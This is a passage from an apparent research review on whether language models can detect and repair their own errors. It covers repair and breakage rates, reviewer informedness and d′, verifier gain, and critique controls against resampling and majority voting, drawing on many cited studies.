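Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and L by CL − CS. This factor is normally between 0 and 1, so the distance shrinks towards zero whatever the starting accuracy. After t rounds, accuracy is L + (CL − CS)^t × (starting accuracy − L).

The erratic reviewer would take accuracy from 80% to 79.0%, then 78.1%, and eventually down to 72.7%. The careful reviewer would take it from 80% to 85%, then 88.75%, and eventually to 100%. Any reviewer with an answer key also has a CL of 1, so it would eventually bring accuracy to 100% too if it ever repaired anything, which is another reason to distrust results that depend on a key.

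Yang and colleagues ran eight models through five rounds and found that the accuracy predicted from a single round stayed close to the measured accuracy. They also measured CL and CS directly in Llama3-8B and found that both hardly changed from round to round.

The rates probably do not stay constant in general, because the reviewer is likely to fix the easiest errors first. Suppose the 50 errors that the careful reviewer fixed were arithmetic slips, and the other 150 came from misreading the question. If the reviewer never detects a misreading, the second round will fix nothing and accuracy will stay at 85%, below the predicted 100%.

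Something like this may have happened in Li's experiments. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept correcting errors through a third round and reached correction rates of 68% and 61%. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, stopped at 20% after the first round. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Li concludes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to fix by looking again. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that the two rates are constant for any one problem. Easy and hard problems can then have different rates, so a single pair of rates no longer describes the whole set.

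Rates measured on one mixture of tasks may also predict accuracy poorly on another. Reitich tested this with a related procedure, in which one model solved arithmetic problems after reading another model's worked solution. Rates pooled across five difficulty levels predicted accuracy with an average error of about 0.8 percentage points when the mixture stayed the same, and 7.1 points when all the problems came from a single level.

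### Measuring change in the text

For an essay or an explanation there may be no answer to compare, so some researchers measure how much the wording changes. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, asked three small models from 2024 to improve their own output ten times in a row and tracked several such measures:

- Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old text into the new one, scaled to the length of the text.
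- Novelty is the share of three-word sequences in the new text that appear in none of the earlier versions.
- Embedding drift compares numerical representations of the two texts, which are meant to reflect their meaning.

The average edit distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Novelty and embedding drift fell almost to zero. On the arithmetic and coding tasks, accuracy stayed flat or dipped slightly. The models kept rewording their answers but tended not to correct the wrong ones.

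These measures can show that a review loop has stopped changing the output, which helps in deciding whether to run more rounds, but not whether the final answer is right. Changing "The answer is 41." to "The answer is 42." replaces one character in 17, an edit distance of about 0.06, yet it may be the only change that matters. A complete rewrite can score far higher and keep the same mistake. DeVilling suggests flagging a loop when embedding drift and novelty both stay below about 0.05, but acknowledges that this may raise false alarms when a right answer is short and stable.

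The same problem affects DeVilling's evidence for outside checks. A single calculation or factual check in the third round raised the edit distance by 28%, which shows that the check led to larger edits, but not that it improved the answer. In a summary of the work, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling says the experiment doesn't prove that models can't correct themselves.

In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), free-form answers tended to drift in meaning over repeated rounds of review, while multiple-choice answers tended to stay the same. Neither kind improved steadily. A low revision rate on a multiple-choice test is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will revise prose.

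### Open-ended tasks

Some open-ended tasks have rules that a grader can check. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people are tempted to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to supply puzzles of this type without copying any already in the test.

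Only 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid. The models then reflected on the failures and tried again, which raised the average pass rate from 23% to 44%. However, outside graders had identified the failures and the models revised only those, so revision could not make a valid attempt invalid. The same is true when an answer key is used to identify the failures.

In 85.4% of the failed revisions, the new puzzle broke the same kind of rule as the old one. A few kinds of failure were very common, so Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance alone would have produced 74.7%. The gap of about 11 points suggests that making a mistake made the models somewhat more likely to repeat it.

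In one case, o4-mini chose the well-known puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day. It remembered the rule against copying but wrongly reasoned that the puzzle, though widely shared, was not part of the test. On the second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the same puzzle.

*RefineBench* (2025) covers a wider range of work, with 1,000 problems from 11 fields and a checklist for grading each answer. Most models gained little from five rounds of self-review. They had trouble identifying which checklist items they had missed, and reasoning models kept returning to points they had already addressed, which resembles the repetition that Weatherhead and colleagues found. A reviewer may therefore make many changes without reaching the part of the draft that is wrong.

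### Which tasks benefit

The best results for self-review come from tasks with explicit conditions to check. Stav and colleagues tested five models on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model has to set each variable in a formula to true or false so that every clause holds. As in graph colouring, a solution is much easier to check than to find.

All five models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%. Mistral Large changed right answers to wrong ones on 2.1% of all problems, or about 6% of those it had first answered correctly. It failed on most problems the first time, so simply solving every problem again would probably have lost many more right answers, and it must therefore have had some ability to identify them.

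Stav and colleagues also looked at 23 kinds of task in the BBEH reasoning benchmark. Two other models rated how easy each was to verify, and the ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from review. Review raised scores by 13.4 percentage points on puzzles about who is lying and lowered them by 4.3 on film recommendations. The pattern is loose, though. Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out facts such as who lives in which house, gained the most (16.2 points) despite a middling rating. Finding the first mistake in a worked solution to a bracket-matching problem had the highest rating but gained only 3.1 points.

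Some of these gains may have come from weak first drafts. For the BBEH questions without multiple-choice options, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine". The later prompts asked for a critique and then a new solution with reasoning. A model might have done better from the start if the first prompt had also asked it to reason.

Zhang's results raise the same concern. Review raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.0%, correcting 381 wrong answers and making 44 right ones wrong. But Yang and colleagues got 71.0% from the similar Llama3-8B before any review. Zhang's first prompt or settings probably lowered the model's initial score, leaving many easy errors for the review to fix.

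Across Zhang's models, review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Zhang also trained a classifier to decide from the first answer whether to request a review. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective review lost the entire gain. Zhang treats these comparisons as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every classifier was tested on fresh examples.

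### What data would settle the question

For a given task, it is essential to record whether each answer was right before review and whether it was right afterwards. Reitich stresses that both judgements must use the same rule, and that the model, prompt and inputs must stay fixed. The record should also show whether the answer changed, so that the revision rate can be calculated.

An evaluation should grade the result that the pipeline uses. When Qwen2.5-32B reviewed its GSM8K answers, Zhang's software logged 664 failed attempts to change an answer, and the rule for handling them largely determined the final accuracy.

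The sample needs enough wrong drafts to estimate the repair rate and enough right ones to estimate the breakage rate. GPT-4 made nine errors in 200 problems, which would be too few to estimate the repair rate well even if Huang and colleagues had published the individual outcomes. If the work includes several kinds of task, each kind needs its own counts, because the overall result may not hold when the mix of tasks changes.

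Detecting a small net effect requires a large sample. The erratic reviewer made 30 breakages and 20 repairs in 1,000 drafts. If breakages and repairs were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 20% of the time, so even 1,000 drafts would not firmly establish that this reviewer does harm. With 2,000 drafts and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 6%. The careful reviewer's 50 repairs and no breakages are clear evidence that its review helps.

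## Whether models can tell their own errors from correct work

Repair and breakage rates reflect both how well a model notices that a draft is wrong and how well it writes a better one. Researchers measure the first ability separately by checking the reviewer's verdict on each draft against whether the draft is correct.

### GPT-4 judges its own plans

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and judge them in a separate prompt. When GPT-4 rejected a plan, it explained why and wrote another, for up to 15 rounds. VAL, a conventional program that checks plans exactly, graded the last plan for each problem.

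| | GPT-4 rejects | GPT-4 approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is invalid | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| Plan is valid | 1 | 54 | 55 |

GPT-4 came close to rubber-stamping the 100 plans, approving 92 of them. It detected 15.6% of the invalid plans and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the valid ones, so its informedness was about 0.14. Of the plans it approved, 54 (58.7%) were valid, compared with 55% of all 100, a verifier gain of less than 4 points.

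The 92% approval rate overstates how readily GPT-4 approved plans. The loop stopped when GPT-4 approved a plan or reached the round limit, so the table counts only the last plan for each problem and leaves out the earlier rejections. The loop ran for an average of 3.48 rounds on each of 100 problems, so GPT-4 saw about 348 plans and approved about 26% of them.

GPT-4's true informedness depends on how many of the 248 or so earlier plans were valid. If all of them were invalid, GPT-4 caught 87% of the invalid plans and its informedness was about 0.85. If most were valid, its informedness was below zero. When GPT-4 had only one attempt, 40% of its plans were valid, compared with 55% at the end of the loop. Rejecting plans at random would not have raised the rate by itself, so either the verdicts carried some information or the rewriting helped. With VAL as the reviewer, the rate reached 88%.

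### When the same model rejects too much

A year later, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4's verdicts on larger sets of solutions. The table adds results for two kinds of Blocksworld problem to the graph colouring and Game of 24 results described earlier.

| Task | Wrong solutions approved | Right solutions rejected | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, last plans only (2023) | 38 of 45 (84%) | 1 of 55 (2%) | 0.14 |
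| Blocksworld (2024) | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) | 0.66 |
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10%) | 213 of 1,029 (21%) | 0.69 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) | 0.02 |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (7%) | 113 of 118 (96%) | −0.02 |

The two Blocksworld rows describe the same model and the same kind of puzzle. The stopping rule probably explains part of the gap between them.

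Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic as Blocksworld but uses misleading names, such as "succumb" for an action. The renaming alone turned a fairly good reviewer into one that rejected almost everything. In graph colouring, GPT-4's critiques often cited links that did not exist. It kept rejecting right answers and replacing them with worse ones, so self-review cut its success rate from 16% to 2%.

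GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct answer even after calculating that it was right. When Stechly and colleagues showed it only correct Game of 24 expressions, it calculated that 81.6% of them equalled 24 but labelled only 79.1% as correct.

### Strictness and discrimination

A reviewer that approves too much and one that rejects too much may be equally good at telling correct work from errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates this ability from the tendency to approve or reject. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the theory to language models.

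Suppose a reviewer scores each draft by how suspicious it looks and rejects every draft above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the reviewer stricter, so it catches more errors but also rejects more correct drafts. Its discrimination depends on how much higher the wrong drafts score than the correct ones.

If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong drafts, discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. This distance is called d′ ("d-prime"):

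d′ = z(error detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell right from wrong at all.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, used this method on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model answered about 7,200 trivia questions and then judged its own answers. It approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, an informedness of only 0.30. Its d′ was 1.67. A reviewer with the same d′ and a threshold midway between the two curves would catch about 80% of errors and flag about 20% of right answers, for an informedness of 0.60. Gemma was therefore better at recognising its errors than its verdicts suggest, but it rejected an answer only when the signs of an error were strong.

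Gemma did better on wrong answers it had not written. Its d′ ranged from 2.57 for plausible ones to 5.08 for unrelated ones, and it was less inclined to approve. Authorship may not explain the difference, because a model's own errors are usually the wrong answers most plausible to it.

#### Small changes that move the threshold

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open-weight models to check worked maths solutions. In some runs, the conversation already included the model checking and repairing a different solution. This lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, although the request was identical.

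With the main wording, error detection fell by at most 1.6 points compared with having no earlier conversation, and d′ showed no reliable change under any wording. The added leniency happened to be useful, because most of the objections behind false alarms had no merit. In a hand check of 50 false alarms from one model, 41 of the objections were simply wrong. One response described a multiplication as correct and then objected to its "unit isolation".

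The grading instructions can matter even more. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a flawed proof that earned 1 point out of 7 from a human grader. A model gave it an average of 2.94 over 16 attempts with one prompt template, but all 7 points every time with another. Under the first template, the model criticised an inequality for lacking a derivation, while under the second it praised the same inequality as "clear and valid". A single proof is not enough to show whether the second template made the model worse at telling sound proofs from flawed ones or only more lenient.

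#### A pipeline that made reviewers stricter

Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, tested a review pipeline on 137 solutions to eight research-level problems in number theory. Participants in a public challenge had submitted the solutions, so the reviewing models were not judging their own work.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each judged the solutions with and without the pipeline. In the pipeline, the model summarised the written proof and the supporting code separately, listed the problems in each, and then compared the two summaries. Scripts also ran the code and reported the results.

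For written proofs, the pipeline cut false approvals from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts, but the share of correct proofs that the models rejected rose from 28.4% to 35.8%. Agreement with human experts fell from 66.2% to 63.3%.

The experts judged 54 of the 137 proofs correct, so the other rates can be calculated. If any verdict short of "correct" counts as a rejection, error detection rose from about 88% to 92% with the pipeline, while informedness fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The d′ was 1.76 without the pipeline and 1.77 with it, so the models became stricter about written proofs but no better at telling good ones from bad.

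On code, the pipeline cut false approvals from 23.6% to 11.7% of verdicts and raised agreement with the experts from 54.2% to 63.3%. Running the code may have helped by giving the models new evidence, but Sorani and colleagues did not test the parts of the pipeline separately.

### How verifier gain works

Verifier gain measures how much a pipeline benefits from its reviewer, whereas informedness and d′ describe the reviewer itself. Lu and colleagues derive verifier gain from a simple procedure in which a model keeps making fresh attempts at a question until the reviewer approves one.

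Let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the share of right attempts that the reviewer approves, and f its false approval rate. Each attempt has a probability p × a of being right and approved, and (1 − p) × f of being wrong and approved. Any other result leads to a new attempt with the same odds, so rejections delay the outcome without changing the balance between the two. The final answer is right with probability

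p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f).

This is also the share of approved drafts that are right. Subtracting p gives the verifier gain, which can be rearranged as

gain = p × (1 − p) × informedness / approval rate.

For the reviewer in the first section, this gives the same 22 points as the direct calculation. If two reviewers have the same informedness, the one that approves fewer drafts produces the larger gain but requires more attempts.

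To test verifier gain, Lu and colleagues ran the procedure with all 144 pairings of 12 authors and 12 reviewers. They allowed up to ten attempts and kept the last if the reviewer approved none. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts than with three.

Verifier gain can overstate the benefit of retrying rejected answers if a model keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets the same half of the questions wrong on every attempt. If a reviewer approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 75% of the answers it approves are right, which is a verifier gain of 25 points. But retrying never corrects the wrong answers, so overall accuracy stays at 50%. The pipeline achieves the 25-point gain only if it discards rejected answers instead of replacing them.

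Models often repeat their mistakes in self-review. When Jin and colleagues had models answer medical-image questions again without seeing their original wrong answers, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error in 79.0% of cases.

### Why strong models approve more of their own errors

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school maths to science and general knowledge. They compared models reviewing their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families.

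Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate reviewers, but they also approved a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in the same family. When reviewing wrong answers from other families, better solvers approved a slightly smaller share. Verifier gain was largest when models reviewed answers from other families and smallest when they reviewed their own, where it was no higher for better solvers than for weaker ones.

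Lu and colleagues think that reviewers favour answers that resemble their own. They measured how similar each pair of models was by comparing numerical representations of their solutions. The more similar a reviewer was to the model that wrote the answers, the more wrong answers it approved. Among pairs from different model families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain from review. A reviewer that would have made the same mistake would be less likely to flag it.

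Differences in the drafts could explain some of the pattern. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so its drafts have less room for improvement, and the mistakes that remain may be harder for any reviewer to spot. When a strong model reviews drafts from other model families, some of them come from weaker models and have more room for improvement.

Jin and colleagues controlled for some of these differences. Six small vision-language models each judged the same set of wrong answers, which came from all six. The analysis allowed for some reviewers being more lenient and some models' errors being easier to accept. Every reviewer was still more likely to approve its own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A reviewer that approved half of comparable errors by other models would therefore approve about 70% to 90% of its own. Labels cannot explain this result, because the reviewers were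 not told which model wrote each answer. Shared gaps in knowledge or perception are a more likely cause.

#### Reasoning models may have checked already

The gain from self-review was close to zero for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

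These phrases show that a model regularly checked its output, not that the checks worked. But if the explanation is right, a small gain from a separate review does not prove that the model cannot detect its own errors, because it may have already fixed the ones it could detect while drafting.

Review also helped more with Sudoku, logic formulas and maths problems than with questions that depend on knowledge. Someone who does not know a fact usually cannot check it by thinking again.

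### Three models judge their own proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on harder work. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts graded all 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions that the study kept. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong.

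The three models then judged the steps. Over the whole set, informedness was about 0.73 for GPT-5, 0.67 for Gemini and 0.41 for Claude. None of them was a rubber stamp, although Claude called most steps correct regardless of who wrote them. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Gemini favored its own correct steps, approving 92.9% of them but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also missed its own errors more often than the other models' errors, but so did GPT-5 with Gemini's errors, which suggests that they were hard to find. All three models caught Claude's errors most often. GPT-5 judged its own work more reliably than Gemini judged its own.

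Weak reviewers in a wider group of models also erred towards approval. As overall performance fell, the share of wrong steps they caught dropped towards zero and the share of right steps they approved rose towards 100%. GPT-4.1's informedness was only about 0.12.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model wrote correctly with the share it later judged correctly. The second share was usually higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a reviewer that approved every step would get the same score for judging as the model got for solving. A higher score shows that the reviewer caught some errors, but it could still have missed most of them.

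Longer reasoning improved the verdicts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest, on a measure that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. Majority voting over up to 16 quick reviews by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

### Newer models

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 newer models to judge 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. The table gives the results for four of the 11 models. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

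| Reviewer | Valid proofs approved | Invalid proofs rejected | Informedness | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.34 | 1.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 approved more than 60% of the invalid proofs, while GPT-5.5 rejected more than a fifth of the valid ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms came from treating ordinary omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. But the d′ values are close, so if the bell-curve assumption holds, the models seem to differ more in how strict they are than in how well they tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

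These rates probably understate how well the models would judge ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues left out proofs that an automatic reviewer had found easy to judge and kept plausible ones on which its verdicts were split.

However, the verdicts overstate how well the models understood the errors. When Kong and colleagues also required a sound explanation of what was wrong, GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 12.3 points.

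Stronger provers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs. On 31 problems for which the models both wrote and reviewed proofs, the correlation between proving and reviewing ability was 0.78. However, GPT-5.5 made few reasoning mistakes in its own proofs but missed many in the proofs it reviewed.

#### Evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro's own proofs

In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 theorems from theoretical computer science and concluded that a model is a poor judge of its own proofs but a competent judge of another model's. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated reviews were unanimous 93.4% of the time. This suggests that repeating the review adds little, but it does not show how many of the accepted proofs were wrong, because a perfect reviewer would also be unanimous.

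Their evidence for review by another model is stronger. An automated system solved 162 of the problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 165 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. One model then reviewed each of the other's proofs eight times, and the system used these verdicts to choose which proof to submit.

The chosen proofs solved 213 problems, while perfect selection would have solved 217. These totals imply that exactly one of the two proofs was right for 107 problems, and that the system chose the right one for 103 of them. With other cut-offs for the number of favourable reviews, the system still solved at least 205. Both models came from the Gemini family, so a useful second reviewer can come from the same developer.

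### What would settle whether the weakness persists

The results from 2026 do not settle how well the strongest models judge their own work. Kong and colleagues used a mixed set of model-written proofs, and the unanimity figure from Paparas and colleagues measures consistency, not accuracy. Jin and colleagues had the right design but tested small models.

A decisive experiment would apply that design to current frontier models. Each model would write drafts for the same tasks, then judge all the models' drafts, including its own, in a fresh context with the author's name hidden. Formal checks or experts would establish which drafts were right. The sample would include both right and wrong first drafts, to avoid the problem with the 2023 planning results.

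Reviewers would give each draft a score as well as a verdict, so that researchers could compare discrimination at every level of strictness. They would also have to identify the error. The key comparison is between the author and an equally capable reviewer on the same drafts:

- If the author discriminates just as well, authorship is not the problem. Any excess of approvals is then a matter of strictness, which better instructions might correct.
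- If the author does worse, it probably shares blind spots with its own drafts, and a stricter prompt would mostly add false alarms.

The tasks would have to be hard enough for each model to produce several hundred errors. If the two reviewers judged separate samples, each sample would need about 290 wrong drafts to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 80%. Fewer would be enough if both reviewers judged the same drafts.

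Reasoning models may have corrected their easier errors before the review begins. To test for this, researchers could also save the first candidate answer from the model's reasoning and have the model judge both that and its final answer. If it catches many errors in the first answers but few in the final ones, its earlier checks have already removed many of the errors it can detect. If it misses most errors in both, it is poor at checking its work.

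## Whether the critique causes the improvement

An output can improve after review even if the critique contributed nothing, because the review step also gives the model another attempt, more computation and often fuller instructions. Suppose drafts score 60 on average and revisions made after a critique score 66. If the model reaches 65 when asked only to "write a better version", the critique accounts for about one of the six points. Measuring its contribution requires controls that change the critique and hold everything else fixed.

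### Removing the critique

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test in *Constitutional AI*. They gave models prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticised its answer and rewrote it or, in the comparison condition, rewrote it without a critique. A separate model, trained on human judgements of harmlessness, scored the results.

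Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Bai and colleagues read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

The rewriting instruction probably caused much of the improvement. It was to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal, and a capable model can identify help with hacking as such content without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The scoring model was less reliable at high scores, which may have obscured a small benefit from the critiques.

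*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also found that critiques matter most for weak models. Adding a critique step raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On AIME25, a harder competition, its score rose from 0% to 6.67%, or two problems out of 30. However, adding a critique step normally also adds computation, so this comparison alone can't show whether the critique or the extra computation caused the improvement.

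A control that removes the critique should at least keep the revision step. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026), the comparison pipeline drops the critic, but the reviser still rewrites the draft. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) instead has the agent start again with no critique. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a second attempt guided by a critic late in training raised the agent's reward by 7.54 points, while a fresh attempt with the same budget raised it by 0.23. This is strong evidence that critic-guided revision did more than resampling. But the fresh attempt lacked both the critique and the earlier attempt, so seeing the earlier attempt may explain part of the gap. The critic had also trained alongside the agent, which does not happen in ordinary prompted self-review.

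### Varying the detail

Stechly and colleagues varied how much detail the feedback contained. A conventional program checked GPT-4's solutions, so the verdicts and critiques were always correct. After a wrong answer, depending on the condition, the program reported only that the answer was wrong, described the first error, or listed every error. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

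In another condition, plain resampling, GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no feedback and no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved in each condition.

| Task | One attempt | Yes/no feedback | First error | All errors | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
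| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | not tested | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In every task except Blocksworld, extra detail made little difference, and resampling kept most or all of the gain. With only 100 problems per task, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

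Extra guesses helped little without the checker. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead of letting the checker choose, GPT-4 solved 6, 14, 42 and 4 problems in the four tasks, almost the same as with one attempt. Most of the improvement outside Blocksworld therefore came from combining many guesses with a checker that reliably recognised a right one.

Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens than rounds of feedback. Each feedback prompt repeats all the earlier attempts, so over 15 rounds GPT-4 processes 105 copies of earlier attempts (1 + 2 + … + 14). Resampling prompts include none, which leaves room for more attempts within the same token budget.

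In Blocksworld, the content of the critique clearly mattered, which does not fit Stechly and colleagues' broader conclusion that the amount of feedback makes very little difference. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when told only that its plan was wrong, but 87% when told the first error and 83% when told all of them. Even with 25 fresh attempts, it solved only 72%.

In Mystery Blocksworld, the renamed version, the program gave the same kinds of feedback, but GPT-4 did no better with detailed critiques than with a bare rejection. An accurate critique seems to help only when the model can use it. These results are a best case for critiques, because a model's own critiques contain mistakes that the program's did not.

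### Matching the cost

An equal-compute baseline uses the same amount of computation without the review. Huang and colleagues used this kind of baseline to test debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 through two rounds of debate on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and the debate's final answer was right 83.0% of the time. That is slightly better than a majority vote over three independent answers (82.5%), the baseline in the original debate study. But the debate used nine responses, and a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The second round of debate didn't improve accuracy, which was already 83.2% after the first. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as a kind of vote, in which the models agree on an answer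 instead of having their answers counted.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made the comparison stricter and extended it to seven methods. Mirzaei tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks, and counted every token (the word fragments in which models write) that each method generated, including those in critiques. Each model also answered every question 16 times independently. Mirzaei drew random samples from these answers to find how accurate a majority vote would be for any given number of tokens.

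No method reliably beat a vote that used the same number of tokens. Methods that had the model inspect its own output accounted for 18 of the 36 comparisons and scored below the vote in all 18. They were reliably worse in ten, although only two of those results remain statistically significant after correction for all 36 comparisons.

In one of Mirzaei's tests, a model wrote eight answers, and then either the model picked the best or a program picked the most common from the same eight. With the smallest model, the program's choices scored 8.0 and 11.3 percentage points higher than the model's on the two benchmarks. With the largest, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

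Rewriting did not recover in the same way. On the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always revised still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the equal-compute vote. The models tested were small, and the result may not hold for current frontier models, whose critiques are probably better.

Mirzaei had to force Reflexion to revise because the normal version stops when the model judges its answer correct. The smallest model judged its answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never wrote a reflection. Its self-review was a rubber stamp, but the method still looked efficient because it did little more than answer once. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a milder case where Self-Refine's feedback step accepted the first draft on most questions. An experiment that lets the model decide when to stop may therefore produce very few critiques to test.

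Voting is not always better than successive revision. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to guide revisions and decide when to stop. On problems from a hard maths competition, it was 11.7 points more accurate than a vote over 20 answers and used almost the same number of tokens. On AIME24, it scored 90.0% against 90.6% for the vote but used about 80% fewer tokens. Successive revision can therefore be a good use of computation, but the benefit here may come from stopping at the right time rather than from written criticism.

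A majority vote also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers. Two essays are almost never identical, so an equal-compute baseline for writing needs another way to choose among drafts, which may itself require a judge.

### Matching the instructions

Matching computation does not isolate the effect of the critique if the review prompt contains a requirement that the first prompt left out. In the concept-writing experiment described earlier, Self-Refine used seven calls to raise coverage by 8.1 percentage points. Huang and colleagues added one sentence stating the missing requirement to the first prompt, which raised coverage by 28.8 points in a single call.

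If the author model starts with every requirement that the reviewer will apply, then any improvement after review can't be the result of the critique adding a missing requirement. Review can still help, because a model may fail to follow an instruction it was given.

### Placebo critiques

Even with equal instructions, text that looks like a critique might help for reasons unrelated to its content, for instance by prompting the model to take more care. A placebo critique tests this by keeping the form of the feedback but removing or replacing the relevant content.

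In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested placebos on writing tasks. They trained a critic from Qwen3-8B and had the original Qwen3-8B revise its own drafts. They kept the drafts, revision prompt and automatic evaluator the same throughout. The drafts averaged 72.33 before revision.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Change in score |
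|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| A fixed critique asking for general improvements | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| The critique of this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the total gain required no critique. The right critique added a further 1.77 points over the best placebo. A detailed critique of the wrong draft did not help, so this part of the gain must depend on the critique's content.

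The trained critic was much better than an ordinary one. When Kim and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B, a larger model without that training, as the critic, the gain over the original drafts was 1.49 points, less than half a point more than with a generic critique. Comparing only with the original drafts would have made gpt-oss-120B's critiques look about three times as useful as they were.

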